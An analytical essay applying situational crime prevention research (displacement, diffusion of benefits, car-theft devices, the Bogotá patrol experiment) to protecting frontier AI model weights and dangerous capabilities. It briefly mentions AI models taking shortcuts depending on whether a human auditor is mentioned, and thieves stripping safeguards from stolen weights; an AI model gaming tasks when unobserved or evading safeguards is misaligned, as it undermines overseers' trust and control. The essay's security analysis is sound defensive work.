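# Situational crime prevention as a framework for protecting frontier AI model weights and capabilities

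## What situational crime prevention is and how it fits AI security

Situational crime prevention is a branch of criminology that tries to reduce specific crimes by changing the immediate setting so that a crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. It does not try to reform the offender. Examples include steering locks, street lights, shop tags and screens on bank counters. In AI security, it raises the question of whether people who want a laboratory's model will give up or go elsewhere if the laboratory secures it. Criminologists have debated the same question about crimes such as car theft and bank robbery since the 1970s and have a good deal of evidence on it, while AI security has very little of its own.

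### Origins in the Home Office

In the 1960s and 1970s the Research Unit of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, studied whether probation hostels and training schools reformed young offenders. The results were discouraging, but they showed that a youth's chances of running away or re-offending during his stay depended more on how the staff ran the place than on his personality or background. Clarke (1997) recalls in *Situational Crime Prevention* that this finding suggested a broader approach. If changing how a hostel was run could prevent misconduct there, changing the design of streets, shops and cars might prevent everyday crime.

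In *Crime As Opportunity* (1976), Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and two Home Office colleagues complained that criminologists cared mostly about "social" prevention, which tries to relieve the deprivation behind crime, and neglected "physical" prevention, which makes crime harder to commit. They also counted damage on Manchester's buses. According to *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on situational crime prevention, the top deck of buses without a conductor had more than twenty times as many incidents as the lower deck, a gap too large to be explained by differences between the passengers on each deck.

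Their other study looked at steering locks, which all new cars in Britain had been fitted with, by law or in practice, since 1971. Thieves took fewer of the locked cars and probably more of the older ones. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that a blocked crime reappears at another time or place, against another target, by another method, as another kind of crime, or through another offender. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, is a fall in crime beyond what a measure covered. Many people expected displacement to cancel the gain from such measures. Clarke (1980), in *Situational crime prevention*, described the conventional view that a physical measure only holds back an impulse, which comes out later and perhaps does more harm.

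### Clarke's definition

Clarke's 1997 book gives the standard definition of situational crime prevention. Situational measures are "directed at highly specific forms of crime". They manage, design or alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and they make crime harder and riskier, or less rewarding and less excusable, "as judged by a wide range of offenders".

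Situational crime prevention requires crimes to be defined more narrowly than a label like "burglary" allows. Clarke cites a study of a British city that found two distinct kinds of burglary. Burglars after cash and jewellery worked on foot in older houses near the centre. Burglars after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car to carry the goods and somewhere discreet to park it. Better security at the point of entry suited the first problem, and better surveillance of parking places suited the second. By that standard, "stealing an AI model" is far too broad a category. An employee who copies a file onto a drive, an intelligence service that spends months inside a network, and a customer who coaxes weapon instructions out of a chatbot have little in common.

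The last phrase of the definition means that the offender's judgement determines whether a measure works. A dummy camera can deter thieves who think it is real, at least for a while, but they may not be deterred by a real safeguard they don't know about.

### The two theories beneath it

Derek Cornish and Clarke supplied the first theory, the rational choice perspective, in the 1980s. It assumes only that offenders have purposes and take some account of effort, risk and reward, often hastily and on poor information. Suppose a person commits a crime when the benefit he expects, *b*, exceeds the effort and risk he expects, *c*. People differ in *b*. A lock that raises *c* to *c + d* stops those whose *b* lies between *c* and *c + d* and does not change what anyone else does. So a lock that a determined thief can beat may still halve thefts if most thieves are not very determined.

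The same arithmetic is less encouraging for advanced AI. If the likely thieves are a few states that value a model enormously, hardly any of them place its value between *c* and *c + d*, so a modest security measure deters almost nobody. This is an inference from the theory, and no one has measured it.

Cornish later added the crime script, which breaks an offence into steps. His script for taking a car to joyride has nine, from gathering tools to driving out of the car park. The offence can fail at any of them, for example because the car park is shut, the owner comes back or the engine will not start. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that computer security has a similar tool, the Cyber Kill Chain, which models the stages of an intrusion. Someone stealing an AI model likewise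 has to get in, find the right file, move it out and run it somewhere.

The American criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published the second theory, routine activity, in 1979. According to the theory, a predatory crime can occur only when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Cohen and Felson attributed the rise in burglary of American homes in the 1960s to more homes standing empty during the day and televisions becoming easier to carry. The College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* counts locks and other security devices as guardians, as well as people.

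Criminologists also use the acronym CRAVED to describe what thieves prefer to steal: items that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. An AI model's weight file has several of these traits. Unlike a television, it can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place. The owner may therefore not notice, and a single theft can supply any number of later users.

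### Five ways to reduce opportunity

Clarke's list of techniques grew from twelve to sixteen, and in 2003 he and Cornish extended it to 25. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* identifies the 2003 extension as a reply to a critique by the criminologist Wortley. The 25 techniques fall into five groups. Ife and colleagues applied all five groups to cybercrime, and the right-hand column of the table gives examples from their survey.

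| Way of reducing opportunity | Everyday example | Counterpart against cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | A steering lock | Automatic software updates and firewalls |
| Increase the risk | A burglar alarm | Identity checks at money transfer services |
| Reduce the rewards | A shop tag that stains a stolen coat with ink | Backups that let a ransomware victim refuse to pay |
| Reduce provocations | Separate enclosures for rival football fans | Quick removal of abusive posts |
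| Remove excuses | A sign reading "Shoplifting is stealing" | Strict, visible rules on a trading site |

Three of the 25 techniques matter most in AI security. Target hardening makes a target harder to reach, as a screen on a post office counter does. Target removal takes away what the offender wants. For example, when phone companies introduced prepaid cards, phone boxes held fewer coins to steal. Benefit denial makes stolen goods useless to the thief, as when a car radio needs a code to work after being removed.

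Target hardening, target removal and benefit denial overlap, as Clarke admits. Cornish and Clarke list the engine immobiliser under hardening, beside the steering lock, but it can equally count as benefit denial, since a thief who gets into the car cannot drive it. Clarke's favourite example of target removal is a Californian Gold Rush mine that was plagued by stagecoach robbers and cast its silver into 400-pound cubes that no gang could carry off on horseback. This looks more like hardening, since the silver was still on the coach. For AI, it matters when each technique works. Hardening protects nothing once somebody gets through, while removal and benefit denial still limit the loss after a theft.

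### What there is to steal or misuse

An AI model's abilities are held in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training sets. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, describes the weights as amounting to one computer file, and equates having that file with having trained the model, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. The security researcher Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, are quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) making a more cautious claim, that in some cases, though not all, the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. Running a large model takes a great deal of specialised computing hardware. Whoever has the weights can also alter them, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the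 result at scale.

Most customers have no access to a model's weights. They use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. The developer can therefore monitor accounts and revoke access when someone misuses the model, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer can't stop misuse of those copies by closing an account.

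A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year and that the gap is shrinking. Someone whom a closed model refuses to help may therefore only have to wait for an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

### Three AI measures on the criminologists' list

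Weight protection is mostly target hardening. The developer leaves the file where it is and makes it harder to reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety policy, which promises "hardening model weight and code security" so that theft becomes extremely difficult for non-state actors and eventually for states. RAND grades such protection from SL1 to SL5, according to how capable an attacker the developer can probably stop.

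Some AI security measures resemble physical crime prevention. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) includes role-based access control, which lets staff reach the weights only if their job requires it, much as an entry phone controls who can enter a block of flats. It also includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a data centre, which resembles screening shoppers at the exit. Both work only if they cover every way out, which for weights means every outgoing connection from every place that stores them. Hardware that let weights run only on approved machines would be a different technique, benefit denial, because a stolen copy would be useless.

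Capability removal, which means training or altering a model so that it lacks a dangerous skill, is target removal. If a model never learned how to make a particular weapon, nobody can coax the method out of it or steal the method along with the weights. Training a model to refuse is closer to target hardening, because the model still has the skill. In practice, removal is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that people with the skill to fine-tune a model (train it further on new material) can often reverse changes that developers make to suppress harmful knowledge. Filtering harmful topics out of the training data seems harder to reverse.

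Access restriction limits who may use a model, or which of its functions they may use, by identity, purpose or place. It combines two of the 25 techniques of situational crime prevention, control of entrances and control of tools. A rule that only vetted laboratories may use a model's most advanced biology functions follows the same logic as limits on spray paint sales to juveniles, an example from the 25 techniques. Because vetted users can be identified by name and account, the restriction also raises the risk of being caught for misuse.

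Clarke separates the targets of crime from its facilitators, the tools used to commit it, such as guns, credit cards and cars. A car can be either, depending on whether the thief wants the car itself or a getaway. Similarly, an AI model is a target for the person who steals it and a facilitator for the person who uses it against somebody else. For the eventual victim, capability removal resembles the proposal, also cited by Clarke, that some Scottish pubs serve beer in plastic mugs, which would make a weapon close at hand less dangerous. Success against theft therefore depends on whether the weights got out, while success against misuse depends on whether the attacker found another tool.

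These labels sort the measures by how they work. Applying them to AI security is an inference from crime prevention and is not evidence that the measures are effective. The success of phone cards, for example, does not show that capability removal succeeds.

### Earlier transfers to computers and AI

Criminologists applied the framework to online crime well before anyone worried about model weights. *Superhighway Robbery* (Newman and Clarke, 2003) went through the vulnerable points of online commerce and applied the sixteen techniques of the time to each. One chapter covers information as a "hot product", the criminologists' term for goods that thieves prefer.

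Sixteen years later, Ife and colleagues found that security engineers and environmental criminologists still rarely drew on each other's work. They matched existing defences to criminological theory and proposed new ones. They also raised a problem that applies directly to AI, which is that offenders can move online with almost no effort. When a blacklist blocks a server that sends spam, the operator changes its address and carries on, while a burglar would find it much harder to move to a new neighbourhood. If people seeking AI capabilities can switch models as easily as spammers switch addresses, evidence from housing estates and car parks will make restrictions look more effective than they are.

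Hayward and Maas (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Stealing weights is a crime against AI, and using a model to plan an attack is a crime with AI, though the same group could well steal the weights in order to carry out the attack. *The New Actor* (2025) makes similar divisions, as does Maras (2026) in *AI crime*, whose classification begins with crimes against the machine. Some of the newest research studies crimes by AI, treating the system as the potential offender. For instance, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests whether a note about a human auditor makes AI models take fewer shortcuts.

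Little published work applies situational prevention to model weights or dangerous capabilities. None of the works above measured whether restricting one model led thieves or misusers to turn to another.

### Objections to the approach

Left-wing and liberal critics have long complained that situational prevention ignores motives and treats symptoms while poverty and neglect go on producing offenders. Clarke replies that opportunity is itself a cause of crime. He cites an experiment from the 1920s in which Hartshorne and May gave some 11,000 children chances to cheat, lie and steal. Very few behaved honestly every time, and a child who was honest in one setting was often dishonest in another. He adds that governments do not know how to bring about some of the social changes critics want, and that crime rose in Sweden after welfare improved. The Swedish point is weak, since much else changed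 in those years, but the experiment does show that behaviour shifts with the setting. The critics' objection has less force in AI security because a developer has no means of reforming a foreign intelligence service.

Critics also object that the theory assumes a calculating offender, when much crime is drunken, angry or impulsive. The weak version of rational choice partly answers this, because it assumes only that offenders are somewhat sensitive to effort and risk. Clarke also points to crimes by very determined people, such as aircraft hijackings, which fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began screening passengers and baggage in the early 1970s. Wortley and others still doubt that calculation explains all crime, and treat provocation and moral excuses as separate causes. A professional thief of AI models probably calculates more than an impulsive offender does, so on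 this point the theory fits AI theft better than it fits impulsive crime.

But such people also adapt. When New York's subway put bullet-proof glass around its token booths, some robbers attacked the booths with burning gasoline. Clarke expects that where the stakes are high, offenders will test new defences and sometimes find a flaw.

Critics call situational prevention unfair because it protects those who can pay and leaves those who cannot exposed to crime. Clarke responds with the example of LOJACK, a hidden transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Many owners cannot afford it, yet it seems to have reduced car theft generally, because thieves cannot tell which cars carry one. *Situational measures and mechanisms* concedes that private precautions may push crime towards poorer people, but argues that public money spent on the worst-hit places would push it back.

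Both replies depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. LOJACK protects other people's cars only because thieves cannot see which cars have it. If a wealthy developer announces strong security, thieves will know to avoid it and may more often target smaller developers with comparable models. The remedy in that case would be public support for weaker firms' security or a common minimum standard.

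Some people object that situational crime prevention threatens liberty, citing cameras, fortress-like buildings and the exclusion of unwelcome groups. The textbook replies that these are faults of particular measures, and that many others, such as separate lavatories for men and women, do not reduce privacy. Among the AI measures, the objection applies most strongly to access restriction, because a developer that vets its users must collect their identities and decide whose purposes are legitimate. Capability removal does not require identifying users, but it also denies the capability to honest researchers.

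## How displacement and diffusion of benefits are measured

To find out whether a preventive measure cuts crime or only moves it, researchers have to count crimes both where the measure applied and where it did not. For much of the twentieth century, few did. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, Weisburd and Green recall that most criminologists took displacement for granted.

### The six forms of displacement

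In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto described five ways a blocked crime can move, and in 1990 Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth, in which someone else commits it. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What changes | Example from ordinary crime | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Drug dealers move to a street that the police do not patrol | A user whom a developer blocks in one country signs up from another |
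| Time | Burglars wait until the watchman goes home | A thief waits for a public holiday, when fewer staff watch the network |
| Target | Robbers switch from banks to petrol stations | A thief turns to a developer with weaker security |
| Method | Burglars come in at the front after the council gates the back alley | A thief bribes an employee instead of breaking into the network |
| Kind of crime | Burglars take up shoplifting | A fraudster who cannot get help with malware goes back to telephone scams |
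| Offender | New dealers serve the customers of one whom the police arrested | A new group makes the same requests after the developer bans the first |

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, uses "displacement" only for changes that offenders themselves make and calls the arrival of new offenders "replacement". This distinction is reasonable for an officer following known burglars. It matters less in AI security, because a developer that bans one group has prevented little if another group soon gets the same help from its model.

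Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more. A count of crimes is therefore not enough, and Guerette advises police to look at the volume of displaced crime, then its severity, then the harm to victims. By that test, displacement is benign if a person gives up on a frontier model and settles for a much weaker one, and malign if a thief stops trying to copy a file and threatens an engineer's family instead.

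### Why a blocked crime may or may not move

When a lock makes a crime not worth committing, a rational offender considers the best substitute he knows about. Displacement occurs if he expects the substitute's benefit to exceed its effort and risk, and otherwise he gives up.

*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, points out that a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has installed tags. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know, so displaced crime tends to stay close to where it started and become less common with distance, a pattern criminologists call familiarity decay. Rival dealers may also keep newcomers out of their territory. Among burglars Bennett and Wright interviewed for a 1984 book, 43 per cent said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some of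 the others took it as a sign of bad luck and went home.

According to the Center, displacement also depends on motivation, and career criminals, addicts and people who offend for money are more likely to move than opportunists or people acting on emotion. This is a problem for AI security, where the thieves who worry developers most are professionals. Developers also publicize their models' names and capabilities, so someone seeking to misuse AI can switch models without the kind of local knowledge that keeps burglars near home. Both points about AI are inferences from the theory.

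Crime can also fall where nobody took any precautions. Clarke and Weisburd named this effect in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) and proposed two explanations.

One cause of diffusion is deterrence, because offenders overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had driven a camera bus round the local schools, and the children did not know which buses to worry about. Annoying phone calls fell by about 20 per cent in parts of New Jersey after the introduction of Caller-ID, though only one or two per cent of customers had the device. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a university whose new cameras covered three of its four car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in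 a year, and fell as much in the fourth car park as in the other three.

The other explanation is discouragement, in which offenders decide the rewards no longer justify the effort, even if the risk has not changed. On a British housing estate, burglars had been emptying coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it.

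Both effects, like LOJACK's benefit to other car owners, depend on offenders not knowing exactly what a measure covers. Clarke and Weisburd suggest fitting trackers like LOJACK for free to a random selection of cars in a high-theft area, though they concede that offenders may eventually test whether a measure is a bluff. A foreign intelligence service that probes AI developers for months would probably do so, while amateurs might be as easy to mislead as the schoolchildren on the buses.

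### Treated area, buffer and control

Guerette's guide sets out the usual design for measuring movement between places. The researcher counts crimes in three areas before and after the measure starts. The treated area receives the measure. The buffer, usually the ring of streets around it, is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area resembles the treated area but is far enough away for the measure to have no effect there. It shows what would probably have happened without the measure, since crime may be rising or falling across the whole city.

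The buffer is hard to choose. There must be a reason to expect crime to move there, and it must not overlap with other schemes. A buffer that is too small misses crime that moved further away, while one that is too large may contain thousands of crimes, which makes a few dozen displaced ones hard to detect. Guerette says there is no right size and suggests trying more than one.

The treated, buffer and control areas in a displacement study need not be geographic. *Assessing Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a bus system as the buffer for a subway, and unprotected convenience stores as the control for protected ones. In principle, a researcher could use one restricted AI model as the treated area and the models that a blocked user would probably try next as the buffer. Counting incidents would be difficult, because no developer can see what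 people do with open-weight copies.

### The weighted displacement quotient

In 2003 Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson published a formula that compares the change in the buffer with the change in the treated area. With A for crimes in the treated area, B for the buffer and C for the control, and with 0 and 1 for before and after, it is:

WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C removes any trend the areas share. The denominator then gives the improvement in the treated area relative to the control, and the numerator gives the change in the buffer on the same scale.

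Suppose that crimes in the treated area fall from 100 to 70, crimes in the buffer rise from 200 to 210, and crimes in the control area stay at 1,000. The numerator is the change in the ratio of buffer crimes to control crimes, 0.210 − 0.200 = 0.010. The denominator is the corresponding change for the treated area, 0.070 − 0.100 = −0.030. The quotient is −0.33, which means that a third of the reduction was displaced to the buffer, leaving a net reduction of 20 crimes.

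A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the gain, and −1 means that it cancelled all of it. Below −1, displacement exceeded the gain. If the buffer in the example had risen to 240, the quotient would be −1.33 and there would be ten more crimes in total than before. Positive values indicate diffusion. A buffer that fell to 190 would give +0.33, and one that fell to 160 would give +1.33, meaning that the measure benefited the buffer more than the treated area. These readings hold only if the treated area improved relative to the control. If it got worse, the denominator becomes positive and the sign of the quotient reverses.

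Guerette applies the formula to a project in a deprived neighbourhood of Lancashire, England, that combined enforcement, youth work, and better lighting and fencing. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. He gives the quotient as 0.411, but it is 0.26 when calculated from his counts. If crime in both areas had changed at the same rate as in the control area, the treated area would have had about 214 crimes and the buffer about 184, so the project prevented roughly 104 crimes in the treated area and 27 in the buffer. The second number is 26 per cent of the first, which agrees with the lower quotient, and the two add up to 131, the total Guerette reports. The error does not change his conclusion that the benefits spread.

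A more serious weakness of the quotient is that it comes without a margin of error. If crimes occur independently at a steady rate, a buffer with about 200 of them in each period will often change by 20 or more by chance alone. In the worked example, the observed rise of 10 is compatible with a true change anywhere between a fall of 30 and a rise of 50. The true quotient could be +1 or worse than −1.5, so although the calculation shows a third of the gain being displaced, the data are equally consistent with no displacement. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, used the quotient to assess extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, and acknowledge that it has methodological problems. A later variant, which subtracts the changes instead of dividing them, does have a known margin of error. By that margin, if each area has about 100 crimes, a measure has to reduce the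 total by about 40 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### What the reviews found

Because single evaluations are noisy, reviewers pool them. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, 102 of which had tested for either effect. These contained 574 observations, since one evaluation could cover several forms of displacement or several places. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. They judged 26 per cent consistent with displacement and 27 per cent with diffusion.

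The breakdown by form covers 572 of the observations.

| Form | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Criminologists often cite the two totals as evidence that displacement and diffusion are equally common. That result depends on movement between places, which accounts for nearly half of the observations in the table and two thirds of the diffusion. Without it, 300 observations remain, of which 84 (28 per cent) suggest displacement and 52 (17 per cent) suggest diffusion. The numbers for method and time are small, and researchers may have checked for those forms mainly where they already suspected them, so the difference could shrink with better data. Even so, the reassuring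 overall result does not apply equally to every form, and the table does not cover changes of offender.

The percentages also don't measure the size of a shift, since a shift of three crimes and a shift of three hundred each count as one observation. Only 13 of the 102 studies had the data to estimate the net effect across the treated area and its surroundings. In those studies, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the intervention. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the studies were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions, and that a few claimed displacement or diffusion without giving any data.

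Older reviews had similar findings. Of the 33 studies that John Eck reviewed in 1993, three showed substantial displacement. *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that a 1994 Dutch review of 55 studies found no sign of displacement in 22 and only partial displacement in the other 33, meaning that less crime moved than the measure had prevented.

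*Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed police crackdowns, patrols and similar work in small areas. Of 44 eligible studies, 16 had before-and-after counts for a treated area, a buffer and a control. On average, crime fell significantly in the treated areas. Any increases nearby were not significant, and diffusion was more likely than displacement. Pooled results from 20 studies of interventions in larger areas, published in 2014, show no significant displacement or diffusion. Later estimates for situational measures, which used odds ratios instead of simple tallies, again found diffusion and spatial displacement to be roughly equal. The agreement between these reviews is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share some authors and many studies.

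More recent work has not filled the gaps. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, searched for studies published up to March 2021. Its report, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, found that few evaluations of crime and security deterrence look at side effects.

### The Bogotá experiment

The strongest evidence against the optimistic view comes from Colombia. In 2016 the city government of Bogotá believed the reviews and wanted to concentrate its police and services on the worst streets. Blattman, Green and colleagues persuaded it to choose among those streets at random, and *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019) reports the experiment. Of 1,919 street segments, each running between two intersections, they assigned 756 to extra police patrols and 201 to better lighting and clean-up, with 75 receiving both. For eight months, the patrolled segments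 got 77 minutes of police time a day on top of the usual 92. Bogotá hired no new officers to provide the extra time.

To detect whether crime had moved, the researchers sorted the untreated streets by their distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500, and more than 500. They had police data for every street in the city, including nearly 78,000 segments outside the experiment but within 250 metres of it. They also surveyed about 24,000 residents, in case the extra police had changed people's willingness to report crimes.

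The treated streets had about 100 fewer crimes over the eight months, which is within the range of chance. Across the city, the best estimate was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2 per cent, made up of about 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. None of these totals is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between property and violent crime is. The researchers do not treat the rise as established, but their confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than 2 to 3 per cent in total crime. In the published version, Blattman and colleagues (2021) put the limit at 2 per cent.

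The result also suggests why earlier studies might have missed displacement. Some 900 extra crimes spread over 78,000 streets is roughly one for every 85 streets, too few to detect in a study of a few blocks. The typical earlier trial of concentrated patrols had fewer than 30 locations in each group. Blattman and colleagues argue that even taken together, those studies almost certainly cannot rule out large harmful spillovers.

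The Bogotá study explains the split between property and violent crime by reasoning that a thief who meets a patrol still wants money and goes round the corner, while a fight prevented tonight may never happen. This fits rational choice theory and an experiment the study cites, in which drunk drivers in India took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. The Bogotá findings concern patrols, so they do not show that immobilisers or screens displace crime. They do suggest that displacement is likelier when the motive is lasting and calculated, as it would have to be for the theft of a frontier model.

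### What the studies could not detect

Weisburd and Green showed how easily studies can miss displacement, using an experiment in Minneapolis in which police stepped up patrols at 55 of 110 crime hot spots. They drew a two-block buffer around each hot spot where emergency calls had fallen significantly. One of these hot spots had 49 fewer calls, and its buffer had 1,116 calls a year. Even if all 49 had moved into the buffer, calls there would have risen by about 4 per cent, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Nine of the 20 buffers overlapped with others. Weisburd and Green concluded that such studies are biased towards finding no displacement, because researchers design them to detect the main effect and think about side effects later.

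Displacement and diffusion can occur together and cancel out, so that the buffer area looks unchanged. A preventive measure will look more effective than it was if offenders move into the control area and raise crime there, and less effective if its benefits spread there. When London Underground put cameras in some stations in the 1970s, thefts and robberies also fell at nearby stations without them. The researchers thought this was a coincidence that complicated their evaluation, but Clarke and Weisburd think it may well have been diffusion.

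Pease objected more generally that even total displacement would go undetected if blocked burglars scattered into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, because each of those crimes would rise by too little to notice. The data also miss some displaced crime altogether. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing mentions offenders who move to another police force's territory, take up internet fraud, or switch to shoplifting, which shops seldom report. Most evaluations stop within two years, although offenders may need time to find a new method.

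After an English scheme gated the alleys behind houses, burglars began to use front doors and other ways in more often, though not straight away. Burglary still fell substantially. Few evaluations have tracked methods this carefully. By 2014 only two had interviewed offenders about where they went next. One was a study of drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, designed from the start to detect displacement. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the researchers also watched the streets and interviewed police officers. They found that the benefits spread to nearby areas.

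The reviews are therefore most informative about movement between neighbouring places, which matters least for AI because an attacker can reach a developer from another continent. The likely substitutions are a change of target (to a less careful developer), method (from hacking to bribery) or offender. The evidence on these is thin, and for target and method it leans slightly towards displacement.

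Theft of model weights raises a further problem because the crime is rare. If nobody stole a developer's model before or after the intervention, the quotient is undefined because its denominator is zero.

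## What theft-proofing did to car crime and card fraud

Car theft is the closest well-studied parallel to the theft of model weights. Cars are valuable, thieves often resell them, and manufacturers have been adding anti-theft devices for more than sixty years. The records are also unusually good. According to *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a Home Office study (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), owners in England and Wales report more than 90 per cent of vehicle thefts to the police, probably because insurers require it. Registration data show how many cars of each model and age there were to steal. Researchers can therefore check whether thieves moved from protected cars to unprotected ones, a question on which the general reviews have little evidence.

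### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

West Germany was the first country to make anti-theft devices compulsory. Its rules took effect in July 1961 and allowed several kinds of device, but the manufacturers all chose the steering lock. Every new car and all but the slowest new motorcycles had to comply immediately, and owners of existing vehicles had until the end of June 1962.

*Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) traces the results over nearly three decades. In 1963, the first full year in which all German vehicles had locks, thieves took 20 per cent fewer vehicles than in 1960. A 1976 Home Office study had reported a 63 per cent fall in car thefts, but it mistakenly compared a count that included motorcycles with a later one that left them out. The German police did not count car thefts separately until 1963, so nobody knows how much the locks reduced them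 at first.

Vehicle thefts doubled between 1960 and 1980, but there were also far more vehicles. Between 1969 and 1980 thefts rose by 92 per cent and the number of vehicles by 91 per cent, so the average risk hardly changed, and the risk to cars kept falling. The growth was in thefts of mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70 per cent of the total by 1980. A thief could use the handlebars to force a motorcycle's lock, or lift the front wheel and push the machine away, and the law did not cover the slowest mopeds. Webb takes the rise in these thefts as a sign that some thieves had moved from cars to mopeds.

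Britain began with a voluntary agreement between the Home Office and the manufacturers that covered only new cars. New models had to have a lock from January 1970, and all new cars from January 1971. Thefts nationally were still 42 per cent higher in 1973 than in 1969. The locks did protect the cars that had them, since new cars fell from 20.9 to 5.1 per cent of stolen vehicles in the Home Office sample, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled over the same period.

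The two countries got different results because thieves stopped by a steering lock had different alternatives. In London in 1973, only 37 per cent of cars had one, so someone who wanted a ride home could leave a new car and take an older one nearby. In West Germany, every car had a lock after mid-1962, and the closest alternative without a good lock was a moped.

Not all of the extra risk to older British cars was displacement. Car theft was already rising in the 1960s, and without a control group the study could not measure how much it would have risen anyway. Later figures suggest the locks helped once most cars had them. From 1980 to 1990, the rate of car theft in England and Wales rose only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles, while the rate of theft from inside vehicles doubled, from 154 to 319. Some of the increase in thefts from inside vehicles may be displacement, but car stereos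 were also becoming common and victims were reporting more of these thefts.

The locks also seem to have put off casual thieves more than professional ones. The share of stolen cars that police recovered fell from about 80 per cent in the early years to about 60 per cent by the early 1990s, and joyriders, unlike people who steal for money, usually abandon the cars they take.

American manufacturers fitted steering locks to new cars from 1969. In a 1974 FBI survey, cars with locks made up nearly 58 per cent of cars on the road but 45 per cent of those stolen, so thieves were about 40 per cent less likely to take a locked car than an unlocked one. Comparisons like this exaggerate the locks' effect. A theft that moves from a locked car to an unlocked one counts twice, because it lowers the first group's theft rate and raises the second's. The cars without locks were also older, and older cars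 tend to belong to poorer people, who more often have to park on the street in high-crime areas.

### Engine immobilisers

An electronic immobiliser stops the engine from starting without the right key, so a thief who gets into the car can no longer hot-wire it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, but manufacturers began fitting them before then. About 20 per cent of new Dutch cars had one in 1994, and all did by 1998.

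*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this sudden change as a natural experiment. It followed 24 common car models through the Dutch register of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008. Because different models got the device in different years, the study could separate the device's effect from the effects of a car's model, age and year of manufacture and from the general trend in theft. It could also measure displacement directly by comparing the theft risk of older, unprotected cars before and after the protected version of the same model went on sale.

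The working paper behind *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) reports a 72 per cent lower theft risk for protected cars, a 26 per cent higher risk for unprotected ones and a net reduction of 46 per cent. These numbers are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the theft rate, which approximate percentage changes only when they are small. Converted, the coefficient of −0.46 multiplies a protected car's risk by e^−0.46, or 0.63, and the coefficient of +0.26 multiplies an unprotected car's risk by 1.30. A protected car's risk was therefore about 51 per cent lower than an unprotected car's, which agrees with the raw data of 1.87 thefts per thousand cars with the device and 3.89 per thousand without. The published version puts the net reduction at 40 per cent. Preventing one theft takes 34 devices at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros, and the working paper cites an estimate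 that a vehicle theft costs society 6,600 euros.

The net figure is best read as the effect once every car has an immobiliser. If a share *p* of cars has one, the average risk is 63*p* + 130(1 − *p*), where 100 is the risk without immobilisers. This falls below 100 only when *p* exceeds about 45 per cent. That threshold is rough, because the 30 per cent rise for unprotected cars is an average over the whole period, and its margin of error runs from almost no rise to a rise of about two thirds. The rise must have been smaller at the start, when thieves had few protected cars to turn away from. Still, the arithmetic suggests that immobilisers did little to reduce total theft while most cars lacked them.

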